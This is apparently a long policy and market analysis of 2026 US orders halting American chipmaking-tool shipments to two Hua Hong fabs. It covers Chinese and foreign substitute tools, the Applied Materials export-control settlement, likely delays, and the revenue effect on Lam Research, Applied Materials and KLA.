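Huali should be able to use many of its 28-nanometre machines on a 7-nanometre line. In 2022 SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* argued that SMIC could use almost all its 14-nanometre equipment for 7-nanometre chips, though Huali is starting further back than SMIC did.

Suppose a fab can process 38,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres, and a 7-nanometre wafer takes three times as much etching. A line making 3,000 7-nanometre wafers a month would need the etching capacity of 9,000 28-nanometre wafers, about 24% of the fab's total. Huali could free that capacity by making fewer 28-nanometre chips, as long as the machines were precise enough. The halt may therefore do little to stop a small first line at Fab 6. It would do more to limit later growth, especially at Fab 8a, which, if still under construction, has no older production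 line to take capacity from.

Chinese fabs also seem to have bought machines early. *China Semicap*, a report by the broker Bernstein (Lin, Rasgon et al., 2026), found that KLA's revenue from China grew by 28% a year from 2018 to 2024 and ASML's by 32%. Both then fell by a high single-digit percentage in 2025, although Chinese competitors offered few alternatives to either company's machines. The analysts read this as a sign that customers had brought purchases forward. A stock of KLA machines would be especially valuable to Huali, but there is no public evidence of how many it has.

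The group might also move machines between its own fabs. In October 2026 its listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, disclosed equipment leases with other companies in the group. It also listed Huali Integrated Circuit, the probable owner of Fab 6, as a sister company. The leases became connected transactions only after Hua Hong Semiconductor bought Huali Microelectronics, so they may be left over from the split between Fabs 5 and 6. But a similar arrangement could let Fab 6 use machines bought for another fab. US rules can cover transfers inside China, but BIS would find a move between two fabs in the same group much harder to detect than an export.

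### Machines from American companies' overseas factories

Lam Research and Applied Materials both have factories in Southeast Asia. index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia* reports that Malaysia and Singapore have gained share in China's tool imports. Companies also move production for cost and capacity, so this shift doesn't show evasion, but it makes the legal status of tools shipped from these countries important.

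A machine shipped to China from a third country is subject to the EAR in three main cases:

- It is of US origin, even if it has since left the country.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled American content, in most cases 25%.
- It is foreign-made with American technology, or contains a chip that is, and one of BIS's foreign direct product rules covers that type of machine and that destination.

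Since December 2024, the third test has also covered advanced machines from foreign subsidiaries that may have been getting around the limits on US companies and citizens, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. It did not cover less advanced machines bound for Hua Hong, which was not on the Entity List when the letters were sent.

An ordinary etching machine that an American subsidiary builds in Malaysia from mostly foreign parts could therefore fall outside the EAR, in which case a letter under section 744.23(b) would not cover it. This gap is why McGuire's demand about subsidiaries matters. The limits on US companies and citizens might still keep the parent company's staff from helping with the sale.

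#### The Applied Materials case

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for misjudging the boundary between American and foreign-made machines. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes the case.

Applied built ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sold them to SMIC. In spring 2020, its trade staff expected new restrictions and began planning a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would partly build each machine, then send it and the remaining parts to a South Korean subsidiary, which would finish and test the machine before shipping it to SMIC. BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter about SMIC on 25 September. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

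Applied's trade staff believed that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, and they relied heavily on the hours of labour done there. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because production had begun in the United States for a particular SMIC order and nearly all the remaining parts also came from there. The 25% test did not apply because it covers only foreign-made goods.

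The same implanters' outer enclosures and factory interfaces, which provide automation and safety features, came from Asia and went to SMIC from Singapore. SMIC could receive these parts without a licence because they contained too little controlled American content to fall under the EAR and no foreign direct product rule covered them. But it could not use them without the modules from Gloucester.

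Applied shipped equipment for 54 implanters through Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, and tried to ship two more. The 56 transactions were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was twice that, the legal maximum. BIS (2026) said the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer worked for the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

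The settlement gives Applied a strong reason to follow the Hua Hong letters closely. Applied must audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027, so the first audit covers the months when any letter would have arrived. If Applied fails to pay or to finish the audits, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports.

Under BIS's reasoning, a toolmaker can't finish an American machine abroad and treat it as foreign. The reasoning is less restrictive for a subsidiary that builds machines from parts bought outside the United States, because BIS's conclusion concerned a case with "little or no" such parts. Building machines this way is slower and more expensive, but a large toolmaker could already have a factory that does it.

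The case also provides rare evidence of how long a restriction can delay shipments. Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on 21 September 2020 and its first through Korea in March 2021. With a plan already drawn up, Applied needed about six months to get round the restriction. During that time, SMIC's leaders told Applied that implanters were the "bottle neck" in expanding one of SMIC's subsidiaries. The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last shipment, too late to keep the machines out of SMIC's fabs.

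### Japanese, Dutch and Korean suppliers

The documents from the Applied case support the industry's warning about foreign competitors. BIS found that Applied knew these competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC. One manager wrote in January 2021 that several competitors were already "knocking on their door" and offering to deliver at once. People trying to keep a customer expressed these worries privately, so they are better evidence than a trade association's public filing.

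Foreign competitors can help more with some machines than with others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of the world market in 2024. American companies had 59% of dry etching, the kind that matters most for advanced chips, and Japanese companies had 29%. Hua Hong therefore has a large alternative supplier in Japan's Tokyo Electron. In deposition, American companies had 61%, Japanese companies 15% and Dutch companies 11%. The American share was much larger in two common types of deposition, at 86% for physical vapour deposition, often used for metal films, and 78% for chemical vapour deposition.

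Chinese fabs were already moving from American to Japanese tools before the letters. Lin and colleagues found that Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by 25% a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 15% for Lam Research and 12% for Applied Materials. They concluded that Chinese fabs cared more about avoiding American tools than about buying Chinese ones.

In 2025 Lam's Chinese revenue rose by 36% while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20%. Analysts say this is because most new demand came from advanced processor fabs, where Lam has a larger share, and because Washington had not banned most dry etching tools. If they are right, the fabs most like Huali's project still wanted Lam's machines when they could get them. Tokyo Electron could probably replace Lam at many steps, but Huali would have to adjust its process and might get worse results at first.

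South Korea is a less certain alternative. A May DIGITIMES article on the Hua Hong letters also reported that China was seeking South Korean partners to evade sanctions. Korean companies have a small share of the market for the main types of equipment, and CSET found that they had lost share in dry etching and in stripping used photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. They may be more useful for secondary machines and parts.

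All this depends on whether allied governments allow the sales. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official quoted by index.vn, said blacklisted Chinese firms can still find alternatives to American technology and that controls imposed by one country alone may be less effective.

### Chinese suppliers

Chinese toolmakers have a substantial share of their home market in some types of equipment and almost none in others. The table gives Bernstein's estimates for 2025.

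| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|
| Dry etching | 31% |
| Deposition | 27% |
| Doping, which includes ion implantation | 13% |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% |
| Lithography | Low single digits |
| All chip factory equipment | 21% |

Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the overall domestic share of China's chip equipment at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts it at 35% for 2025 (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). The association probably counts differently, and it has an interest in showing progress. But the broad pattern is the same, with etching and deposition well ahead and lithography far behind.

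Government pressure is raising these shares. Van Gerven cites reports that Beijing requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new production equipment at home before it will approve an expansion. TrendForce reported the same requirement and a target of 70% for older processes by 2027. If Beijing applied this rule to Fab 8a, Hua Hong was already planning to use Chinese machines for about half of the fab's equipment when the letters went out. But a fab could meet such a quota with cleaning machines and furnaces and still depend on American companies for the most difficult steps.

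Hua Hong has used Chinese tools for some time. ACM Research won orders for cleaning machines for Hua Hong's 28-nanometre lines, TrendForce reported. Fab 6 is the group's only known fab at that node. Hua Hong also uses polishing machines from Hwatsing, according to CSET. On 1 August 2026 Bai Peng, chairman of Hua Hong Semiconductor, promised to do joint research with the etching-tool maker AMEC and to speed up large-scale use of Chinese equipment, Cailian Press reported. In October the group signed agreements with four Chinese toolmakers, according to DIGITIMES. Chinese financial media named Naura, which makes etching, deposition and heating equipment, as one of them.

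AMEC is probably the strongest Chinese candidate to replace some of Lam's machines. Its chairman told a forum that the company had more than 8,800 processing chambers in use on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. TrendForce reported that one of AMEC's etching tools was also in trials on TSMC's advanced lines. SiCarrier has the closest known connection to Huali's 7-nanometre research, but there is no public report that Fab 6 uses its machines for production.

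Market shares overstate what these companies can do for a 7-nanometre line, because they include many machines for memory chips and older processors. CSET warns against using market shares to judge a particular company's abilities. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up extremely thin, even films, Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world market in 2024. index.vn reports that nearly every type of tool now has a Chinese version, though the Chinese versions are not yet as durable as the foreign ones.

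The gap is clearer in measurement tools. In September 2026 Huiran Microelectronics presented an electron microscope that measures the width of chip features. The Yangtse Evening Post described it as the first advanced Chinese tool of its kind for both production and research, but it is for production at 22 nanometres and research at 14. Huali needs to measure much finer features, and to do so on every wafer lot rather than in a laboratory. Yole Group says China still depends on foreign companies for high-end inspection and measurement.

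#### Chinese immersion lithography

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion lithography machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from China's main lithography companies, including an affiliate of SiCarrier. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory maker CXMT.

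Those numbers are small compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML expected to ship in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. The Chinese machines still used some critical Japanese parts, and delays at local suppliers had held back output. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* cites Chinese media reports that the Chinese machines are comparable to a model ASML introduced in 2008.

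To be used in production, a machine that can print test wafers must also stay accurate over thousands of wafers in a row. Reuters' source said the Chinese machine needed more testing, and Tom's Hardware expected it to take many months to qualify for production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that China would reach commercial-scale immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gave 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometre work.

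Chinese lithography machines do little to offset the April letters, because the American toolmakers don't supply lithography equipment. The Chinese machines would matter far more if the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling or servicing theirs, which is the aim of the MATCH Act.

### Spare parts, servicing and materials

A fab can keep running its old machines while it waits for a new one, but it has much less time if it runs out of parts. Etching, for example, slowly wears away the inside of the machine's chamber, so the fab has to replace rings and linings regularly. Pumps, valves and power supplies also fail, and the machine maker's engineers often know best how to fix them.

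Suppose the American etching machines in a fab can run 90% of the time with the maker's parts and engineers, but only 75% of the time without them. If etching is the slowest stage, the fab loses a sixth of its output even though it keeps all its machines. The letters would have this effect only if they cover parts or servicing and BIS refuses to license repairs.

SMIC's experience suggests that a fab can survive such restrictions, but SMIC may have kept its machines going partly with American parts. It bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020, and BIS wrote in 2026 that many were still running. After the Entity List decision, however, Applied asked for hundreds of licences to supply SMIC and continued to ship items that it believed were outside the EAR. Hua Hong could also stockpile parts or buy Chinese copies. Simple rings and linings should be much easier to copy than the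 lasers, sensors and software in an inspection machine.

For some materials, Japan matters more than the United States. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to James, and Japanese companies make most of the rest. A US letter to American suppliers would not affect most of that trade, but a matching Japanese restriction could stop a fab once its stock ran out. Photoresist ages, which limits how much a fab can usefully store.

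In May 2026, SMIC and Hua Hong were setting up a joint company in Shanghai to supply materials and reduce the Chinese chip industry's reliance on the United States, DIGITIMES reported. A shared supply platform could give new Chinese suppliers larger orders and spare them from having to win over each foundry separately. DIGITIMES published its report about three weeks after news of the letters, but the two groups had probably begun planning earlier. Hawks in Washington also see this reliance as a weakness, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* called for countrywide controls on components and consumables as well as machines.

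### How long a delay, by type of tool

The following rough estimates assume that Hua Hong ordered substitutes soon after the letters, that other countries did not join the halt, and that a new machine takes several months to arrive and several more to adjust to the process. Their only direct precedent is SMIC's six-month wait for implanters.

| Type of tool | Likely substitutes | Possible delay |
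|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, heating and polishing | Chinese machines, some already in use at Hua Hong | 0–3 months |
| Etching | Tokyo Electron, AMEC, Naura | 3–9 months |
| Deposition | Tokyo Electron, ASM International of the Netherlands, Naura | 4–12 months |
| Ion implantation | Japanese makers, newer Chinese machines | 6–12 months |
| Inspection and measurement | Machines in stock, Japanese makers for some tasks | 12–24 months without a stock |
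| Lithography | Not needed, since supply is Dutch and Japanese | None from these letters |

Hua Hong can order different machines at the same time, so the delays would overlap, and the line would have to wait only for the essential machine that takes longest to replace. If Huali already had enough inspection equipment in April, the halt might set back an expansion by three to twelve months. If Japan joined the halt, the delay would be considerably longer, because Hua Hong would then have to rely on Chinese machines for the hardest etching and deposition steps.

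If Huali was short of inspection equipment, it might start production anyway, checking fewer wafers and accepting more faulty chips, rather than wait two years for a good substitute. The halt would then reduce the yield instead of delaying the opening, and the loss would be almost impossible to see from outside.

The letters also arrived only eight months before Huali aimed to be making its first few thousand wafers a month. These machines take so long to deliver and adjust that, if the target was realistic, Huali must already have had much of the equipment for that first line. The halt is therefore more likely to slow the growth planned for 2027 and later than to stop the first chips.

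## What the order cost Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA

If Huali already had most of the machines for its first 7-nanometre line by April, the American toolmakers mainly lost the orders that would have followed. The loss was probably no more than two or three per cent of revenue at KLA and Applied Materials, too little to detect in their results while spending on AI chips is pushing their sales to records. Lam Research may have lost more.

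### Share prices on 28 April

On the day the story broke, Lam closed down 3.1%, KLA 4.7% and Applied 5.8%, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Freifeld reported in an early version of the story that all three had fallen between 4% and 6% after the news, so Lam must have recovered a little before the close.

The early version also reported a 3.5% fall in Hua Hong's shares that Tuesday, but the fall was almost certainly not a reaction to the news of the letters. Hong Kong's stock exchange closes at 4 a.m. New York time, and Reuters seems to have published later, during the American day.

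At least part of the fall in the three American companies' shares was a reaction to the news, but it is hard to say how much. Reuters did not compare them with an index of chip shares, and the whole sector may have been falling for other reasons. If chip shares in general lost 2% that day, for example, only 2.7 points of KLA's 4.7% fall would need a separate explanation.

The falls also look too large for an order about two factories. KLA got 24.3% of its revenue from China in the March quarter. If a company's value is proportional to its future profits, and a dollar of sales earns the same profit in China as elsewhere, a 4.7% fall in KLA's value would match the permanent loss of about 19% of its Chinese business (4.7 ÷ 24.3). The same calculation gives about 22% for Applied and 9% for Lam. Two factories are unlikely to account for a fifth of a toolmaker's Chinese sales year after year, because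 chipmakers buy most of a factory's machines when they build or expand it.

Investors may have taken the letters as a sign of wider restrictions to come. The MATCH Act had cleared a House committee six days earlier. But that doesn't explain why Lam's shares fell least, even though Lam depended most on Chinese customers.

### The estimate of "billions"

One of Freifeld's two sources gave the only public estimate of the lost sales, saying that American toolmakers and other suppliers could lose billions of dollars. The source thought this especially likely for companies supplying a plant under construction or one retooling for more advanced chips. Fab 8a seems to be under construction, and Fab 6 seems to be retooling. Reuters didn't give a time period or a breakdown by company, and "other suppliers" could include makers of gases, valves and software.

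The three companies' sales in China were more than $20 billion in 2024. If the two fabs accounted for 5% of that, the companies would lose about $1 billion a year, and at 10% about $2 billion. Losses would therefore reach the estimated "billions" only if the two fabs would have been very large customers for a year, or fairly large ones for several years.

An estimate based on the cost of a new fab is similar. Suppose Fab 8a needs $5 billion of equipment (an invented figure, since the fab's size is unknown). If Beijing's reported quota sends half of that to Chinese toolmakers, $2.5 billion is left for foreign ones, of which lithography machines might take $1 billion. If American companies won two-thirds of the remaining $1.5 billion, they would sell $1 billion of machines over two or three years of construction. The total reaches "billions" only if Fab 8a is bigger than assumed here, or if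 it includes machines for Fab 6 and years of spare parts.

So the estimate is possible but probably near the top of the range. Even if it is right, the loss would be hard to see in the companies' accounts. Three billion dollars over three years is $1 billion a year, shared among several suppliers. Applied alone had revenue of $34.4 billion in the year to October 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Applied Materials Inc Earnings* (2026).

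### What 5% or 10% of Chinese sales would mean

KLA sold $829.6 million of equipment and services to China in the March quarter, the last full quarter before the letters. Its sales to Hua Hong's two fabs are not public. The table shows what KLA and Applied would each lose per quarter if those fabs made up 5% or 10% of their sales to China.

| Company and quarter | Sales to China | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 10%, as a share of total revenue |
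|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLA, to 31 March 2026 | $830 million | $41 million | $83 million | 2.4% |
| Applied, to 26 April 2026 | $2,087 million | $104 million | $209 million | 2.6% |

The effect on profit depends on the direct cost of each sale. KLA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, was 62.4% in the June quarter. At that margin, losing $83 million in sales would reduce its gross profit by about $52 million if it avoided all the direct costs of those sales.

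The real loss could fall outside this range. Fabs buy machines in bursts, and one fitting out a new building may order most of its equipment within a year. If KLA had expected $200 million of orders from Fab 8a over two quarters, it would lose $100 million in each, or 12% of its usual quarterly sales in China, and then almost nothing for a while.

The loss could also be much smaller than 5%. Before April, Hua Hong may already have received the inspection machines it needed. The letters may not cover sales by overseas subsidiaries, and BIS may have granted some licences. A toolmaker that already suspected Fab 6 of advanced work might have stopped selling to it months earlier, so the letter itself would have cost that company little.

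### Sales to China before and after the letters

Applied's sales allow the clearest comparison because its financial quarter ended on 26 April, at the end of the week in which the letters went out, so nearly all of that quarter's sales came before any restriction. Sales to China were $2,087 million in that quarter, or 27% of total revenue. They rose 20% to $2,506 million, or 28% of the total, in the quarter to 26 July (Applied Materials, 2026).

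In the same quarter a year earlier, Applied's sales to China were slightly higher, at $2,548 million, and made up 35% of its revenue. China's share fell by seven percentage points over the year because Applied's sales elsewhere grew by 39% while its sales to China hardly changed. A falling share doesn't show that a toolmaker is losing Chinese customers, and is to be expected during an AI boom elsewhere.

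Applied also uses two different totals to calculate China's share of revenue. China's share for the quarter is 28% in the company's accounts, but finance chief Brice Hill gave it as 26% on 13 August in Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Hill was counting only chipmaking systems and services, which together brought in $8,821 million, so his 26% comes to about $2.3 billion. The remaining $200 million or so of China revenue came from Applied's other businesses, mainly equipment for making display screens, which the Hua Hong letters would not affect.

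China made up 25% of systems and services in the quarter to October 2025, according to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The comparable share for July 2026 was 26%. The 28% for July 2026 is a share of the other total, so comparing it with the 25% would make a one-point rise look like three points.

China's share of Lam's revenue, by contrast, fell from 34% in the March quarter to 26% in the June quarter. Lam's total revenue would have had to grow by 31% in those three months to keep its sales to China level in dollars. KLA's revenue grew by 7% between the same two quarters, and Applied's grew by 15% between its April and July quarters. If Lam's growth was in that range, its sales to China fell by 12% to 18%.

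Lam's 12–18% drop in sales to China is the only change in the three companies' figures that looks like a possible effect of the letters. Lam had more to lose from this kind of order, because its Chinese growth in 2025 came largely from fabs making advanced processors. But sales to China vary a lot from quarter to quarter even without a new rule. Applied's, for example, rose 44% between its April and July quarters of 2025. Lam's drop could simply mean that one large Chinese customer had finished equipping a fab in March.

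For all three companies, the biggest declines in China's share of revenue came before April 2026, so the Hua Hong order can't have caused them. China's share of KLA's revenue fell from 43% in the year to June 2024 to 33% in the year to June 2025, according to KLA (2026), and was 24.3% in the last quarter before the letters. Earlier US restrictions had shut Applied out of about 10% of the Chinese market in its 2024 financial year and more than twice that in 2025, TrendForce reported from an earnings call.

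### What the companies told investors

On Applied's earnings call in mid-May, an analyst asked whether Huawei-related export controls might broaden and delay the company's shipments. Chief executive Gary Dickerson said that Applied could not comment on specific controls, and that its quarterly guidance and outlook for the year reflected all relevant factors, according to the paraphrased transcript in Dolphin Research's *AMAT (Trans)* (2026). He did not say whether Applied had received a letter.

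Applied issued its guidance, or forecast, for the July quarter about three weeks after the letters, so it had already subtracted whatever it expected to lose. Beating that guidance would usually count as good news, but it wouldn't show that the order had cost Applied nothing. KLA probably subtracted its expected losses too, since it was finishing its March-quarter accounts at the end of April.

| Company and quarter | Midpoint of guidance | Actual revenue | Difference |
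|---|---|---|---|
| KLA, to June 2026 | $3.575 billion | $3.66 billion | +2.4% |
| Applied, to July 2026 | $8.95 billion | $9.12 billion | +1.8% |
| Applied, to October 2026 | $10.25 billion | $10.41 billion | +1.6% |

The October figure comes from Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). These results show that the order did not hurt the companies much more than they had expected, but not how much they had expected to lose.

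Applied's forecasts are a better test, and its outlook for China did not get worse after the letters. In November 2025 Applied expected spending on chip factory equipment in China to fall in 2026, and did not foresee significant changes in the restrictions. In February, according to Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), it expected Chinese spending on equipment for mature chips, such as those for cars and sensors, to be about flat. In May, after the letters, it forecast that its own Chinese business would be flat or slightly up. By August it expected its Chinese revenue to rise, led by investment in 28-nanometre foundries.

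The first two forecasts were for the whole market and the last two for Applied's own sales, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, Applied would have been unlikely to raise its China forecast in the next two quarters if it had lost a big customer because of the letters.

The August forecast also suggests a problem with the policy behind the letters. Applied's Chinese growth came from fabs in the same official category as Fab 6. If Applied received a letter and followed it, the new orders came mostly from companies other than Hua Hong. Some of those companies may have been doing what US officials suspected Hua Hong of doing, and what McGuire had alleged about new SMIC fabs.

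KLA's executives did not mention China in their prepared remarks on the June quarter (KLA, 2026). They talked about AI data centres, memory and advanced packaging (the assembly of several chips into one unit). They also forecast revenue of about $4 billion for the September quarter and growth of roughly 20% from the first half of the year to the second.

The risk section of KLA's April filing had said more about how export controls hurt the company. Refused licences had already forced KLA to return "substantial deposits" to Chinese customers, and US customs officers had recently held up some of its China-bound machines because of questions about the customer or what the machine could do. These problems came from earlier controls, but the Hua Hong letters could cause them again. Refunding a deposit reduces a company's cash but not its reported revenue, so sales figures would not show it.

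Applied's balance sheet shows no sign of large refunds. Its contract liabilities, which include customers' advance payments, rose from $2,570 million in late April to $3,271 million in late July. It also doesn't seem to have been left with many machines it couldn't deliver, since its inventories grew by only 3% while its sales grew by 15%. Nvidia, by contrast, had to take a large charge when the US government stopped its H20 sales in 2025. But Applied's totals cover all its customers, so growth elsewhere could easily have hidden a $50 million refund to Hua Hong.

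#### Reading the silence

A company that doesn't mention a restriction may have lost nothing, or too little to matter to investors. Accountants often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit when they judge whether an item matters, although a smaller one can matter too. In the 10% case above, KLA would lose about $52 million of gross profit a quarter, which is a little over 3% of its June-quarter pre-tax profit of about $1.6 billion. KLA could reasonably have left out a loss of that size.

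After Washington extended its blacklist to majority-owned affiliates in autumn 2025, Applied told investors to expect to lose about $710 million in revenue. That estimate is for the 2025 rule, but *Applied Sees >30% Equipment Growth, >50% Packaging Surge in 2026* (TrendForce, May 2026) repeats it a few paragraphs after mentioning Hua Hong, so a reader could mistake it for the cost of the Hua Hong order.

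The $710 million was only about 2% of Applied's annual revenue, yet the company announced it. Losing 10% of its Chinese sales would cost about $835 million a year, and losing 5% about $417 million. If Applied used the same disclosure standard in both years, its silence in 2026 makes a 10% loss less likely. This is only moderate evidence, because the affiliates rule was public and investors were bound to ask about it, while the letters were confidential. Applied was also raising its forecasts by May, so it didn't have to explain a shortfall.

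### Why record revenue does not show that the order cost nothing

The order's cost to each company is the difference between its actual sales and what it would have sold without the order. Growth since last year doesn't measure this, because sales can grow even if the order reduced them. Applied's revenue in the July quarter was a record $9,115 million, 25% more than a year earlier. If the order reduced that revenue by $125 million, it would otherwise have been $9,240 million, up 27%.

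The AI boom probably also made the order cheaper for the companies while it lasted. A company that can't build enough machines for all its customers may be able to give Hua Hong's place in the queue to another customer. In May Dickerson said that Applied's growth was limited by how fast its suppliers could deliver parts. AlphaSense's summary says Hill still reported minor shortages in November. KLA expected faster growth as its suppliers added capacity.

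Suppose a toolmaker can build 100 machines a quarter and has orders for 120, five of them from Hua Hong. The halt removes those five orders, but the company still sells 100 machines, so its revenue doesn't change. Its backlog shrinks from 20 machines to 15. Suppose demand later falls to 90 machines, again including five for Hua Hong. If the halt is still in force, the company can sell only 85, five fewer than it would have sold without the halt.

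KLA described this mechanism in its April filing, warning that it might lose revenue from China unless it could replace Chinese orders with orders that had a licence or didn't need one. Replacements were easy to find in 2026, but that may change if the boom fades or the toolmakers catch up with their orders. Applied is preparing to double its quarterly output of systems by 2028.

A supplier may be able to use the parts and engineers meant for a Fab 6 etching machine on another customer's order, but a finished machine set up for a 28-nanometre line may not suit a 2-nanometre fab in Taiwan. The supplier would then have to rebuild the machine or find a buyer with a similar factory. Many of those buyers are also in China, and some may come under restrictions themselves.

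Losing a sale also means losing later income from parts and servicing. Services brought KLA $820 million in the June quarter, 22% of its revenue, and Applied $1,781 million in the July quarter, or 20%. If a machine sells for $5 million and then brings in $300,000 a year in parts and servicing for 15 years, losing the sale costs $5 million at first and another $4.5 million over the machine's life. Only the $5 million could have appeared in the 2026 results. If the letters also cover parts and repairs for machines that Hua Hong already owns, the companies would immediately lose some of that steady income, as well as money that could have gone into research.

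The letters may even have raised the toolmakers' Chinese sales for a time. Other Chinese fabs had reason to fear they would be next, especially with the MATCH Act moving through Congress, and their safest response was to buy machines while they still could. Chinese customers seem to have done this before. Nobody has shown that this was the reason for Applied's 28-nanometre orders in the summer of 2026, but if it was, some of the company's record revenue came from sales it would otherwise have made in 2027 or 2028. In November Applied expected its Chinese business to keep growing in 2027, though more slowly than its AI markets, and to make up less than 25% of the total.

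## Is the halt lasting policy or a bargaining position?

How much business the toolmakers ultimately lose depends on how long the letters stay in force. The letters were probably still in force in early December 2026, but no public record confirms this.

Reuters, in a report printed by The Standard, described the letters as a continuation of recent years' controls on chipmaking tools, and FDD called them part of "a concerted effort" to keep American chipmaking equipment from China's AI sector. Others see them as a reversible step by an administration that trades export controls for other things it wants from Beijing. Officials haven't explained their motives, so the best evidence is how they handled other controls at about the same time.

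### A tool control that Washington did trade

The strongest evidence that the halt is a bargaining position is the suspension of the affiliates rule. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 to stop blacklisted organisations from buying freely through companies they at least half owned. It suspended the rule about six weeks later in response to trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports* (S and Chakravarty, 2025) reported that Applied Materials expected the suspension to restore about $600 million of sales over its financial year. The administration has already given up a restriction on chipmaking tools, then, as part of a truce with Beijing.

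BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep suspending its own export controls on 16 US organisations for two months. The ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Negotiators held that round in New York and Washington in September, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) notes. The matching dates strongly suggest that the American extension was one side of an exchange.

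The affiliates rule would probably not have covered Fab 6 anyway, because Hua Hong was not on the Entity List when BIS sent the letters. The rule would matter if BIS later listed Hua Hong Group. If the rule were in force, the listing would automatically cover every company at least half owned by the group, which might include the likely owner of Fab 6. It would not cover Hua Hong Semiconductor if the group's stake stayed below half. While the rule is suspended, BIS would have to list each company by name.

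### Blacklistings on hold

The administration has also held back new names for the Entity List. In June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the additions (*DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, Malay Mail, 2026). One source said at least 75 of the companies were Chinese organisations working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Reuters didn't report whether Hua Hong was one of them.

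Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay but said it used many tools "on a daily basis". The list had gone without additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

Reuters reported in January 2026, in an article carried by Air Freight News, that the Commerce Department had put actions restricting trade with China on hold after the truce. The Hua Hong letters were therefore an exception, and officials must have thought the two factories important enough to justify one.

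Officials may also have chosen a letter because of the freeze, since an Entity List notice would have been public. On this account, they wanted to stop a 7-nanometre project as quietly as they could, which would explain why BIS acted against Hua Hong but left CXMT off the list. Still, Hua Hong was bound to notice when its suppliers stopped shipping, so officials can't have expected to keep the order from Beijing for long.

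On 8 June the Pentagon published an updated list of Chinese military companies that includes SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). That list mainly affects what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy. Washington publicly named CXMT as a military company in the same month that it was holding back the listing that would have restricted CXMT's purchases of American machines.

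### Nvidia's H200

Critics of the administration often cite its decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind the company's best. President Trump announced it in December 2025. In January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began to judge applications case by case, provided the exporter met certain security, testing and production conditions.

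The H200 decision is weaker evidence about the Hua Hong halt than the affiliates rule is. If it was a concession, Beijing was slow to accept it. No H200s had reportedly reached China by the May summit, because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Around the time of the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales to several Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. The first official confirmation that the chips were shipping came at a House hearing on 14 July, according to Legis1.

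The H200 decision more likely had a commercial motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export restrictions deprive American companies of a huge market and speed up China's effort to make its own chips. An official could accept that argument for finished chips and still want to keep China from getting the machines to make them. But the decision shows that the administration will loosen a long-standing security control when it sees an economic benefit.

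### What happened in Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, about three weeks after BIS sent the letters. There is no public evidence that they discussed Hua Hong.

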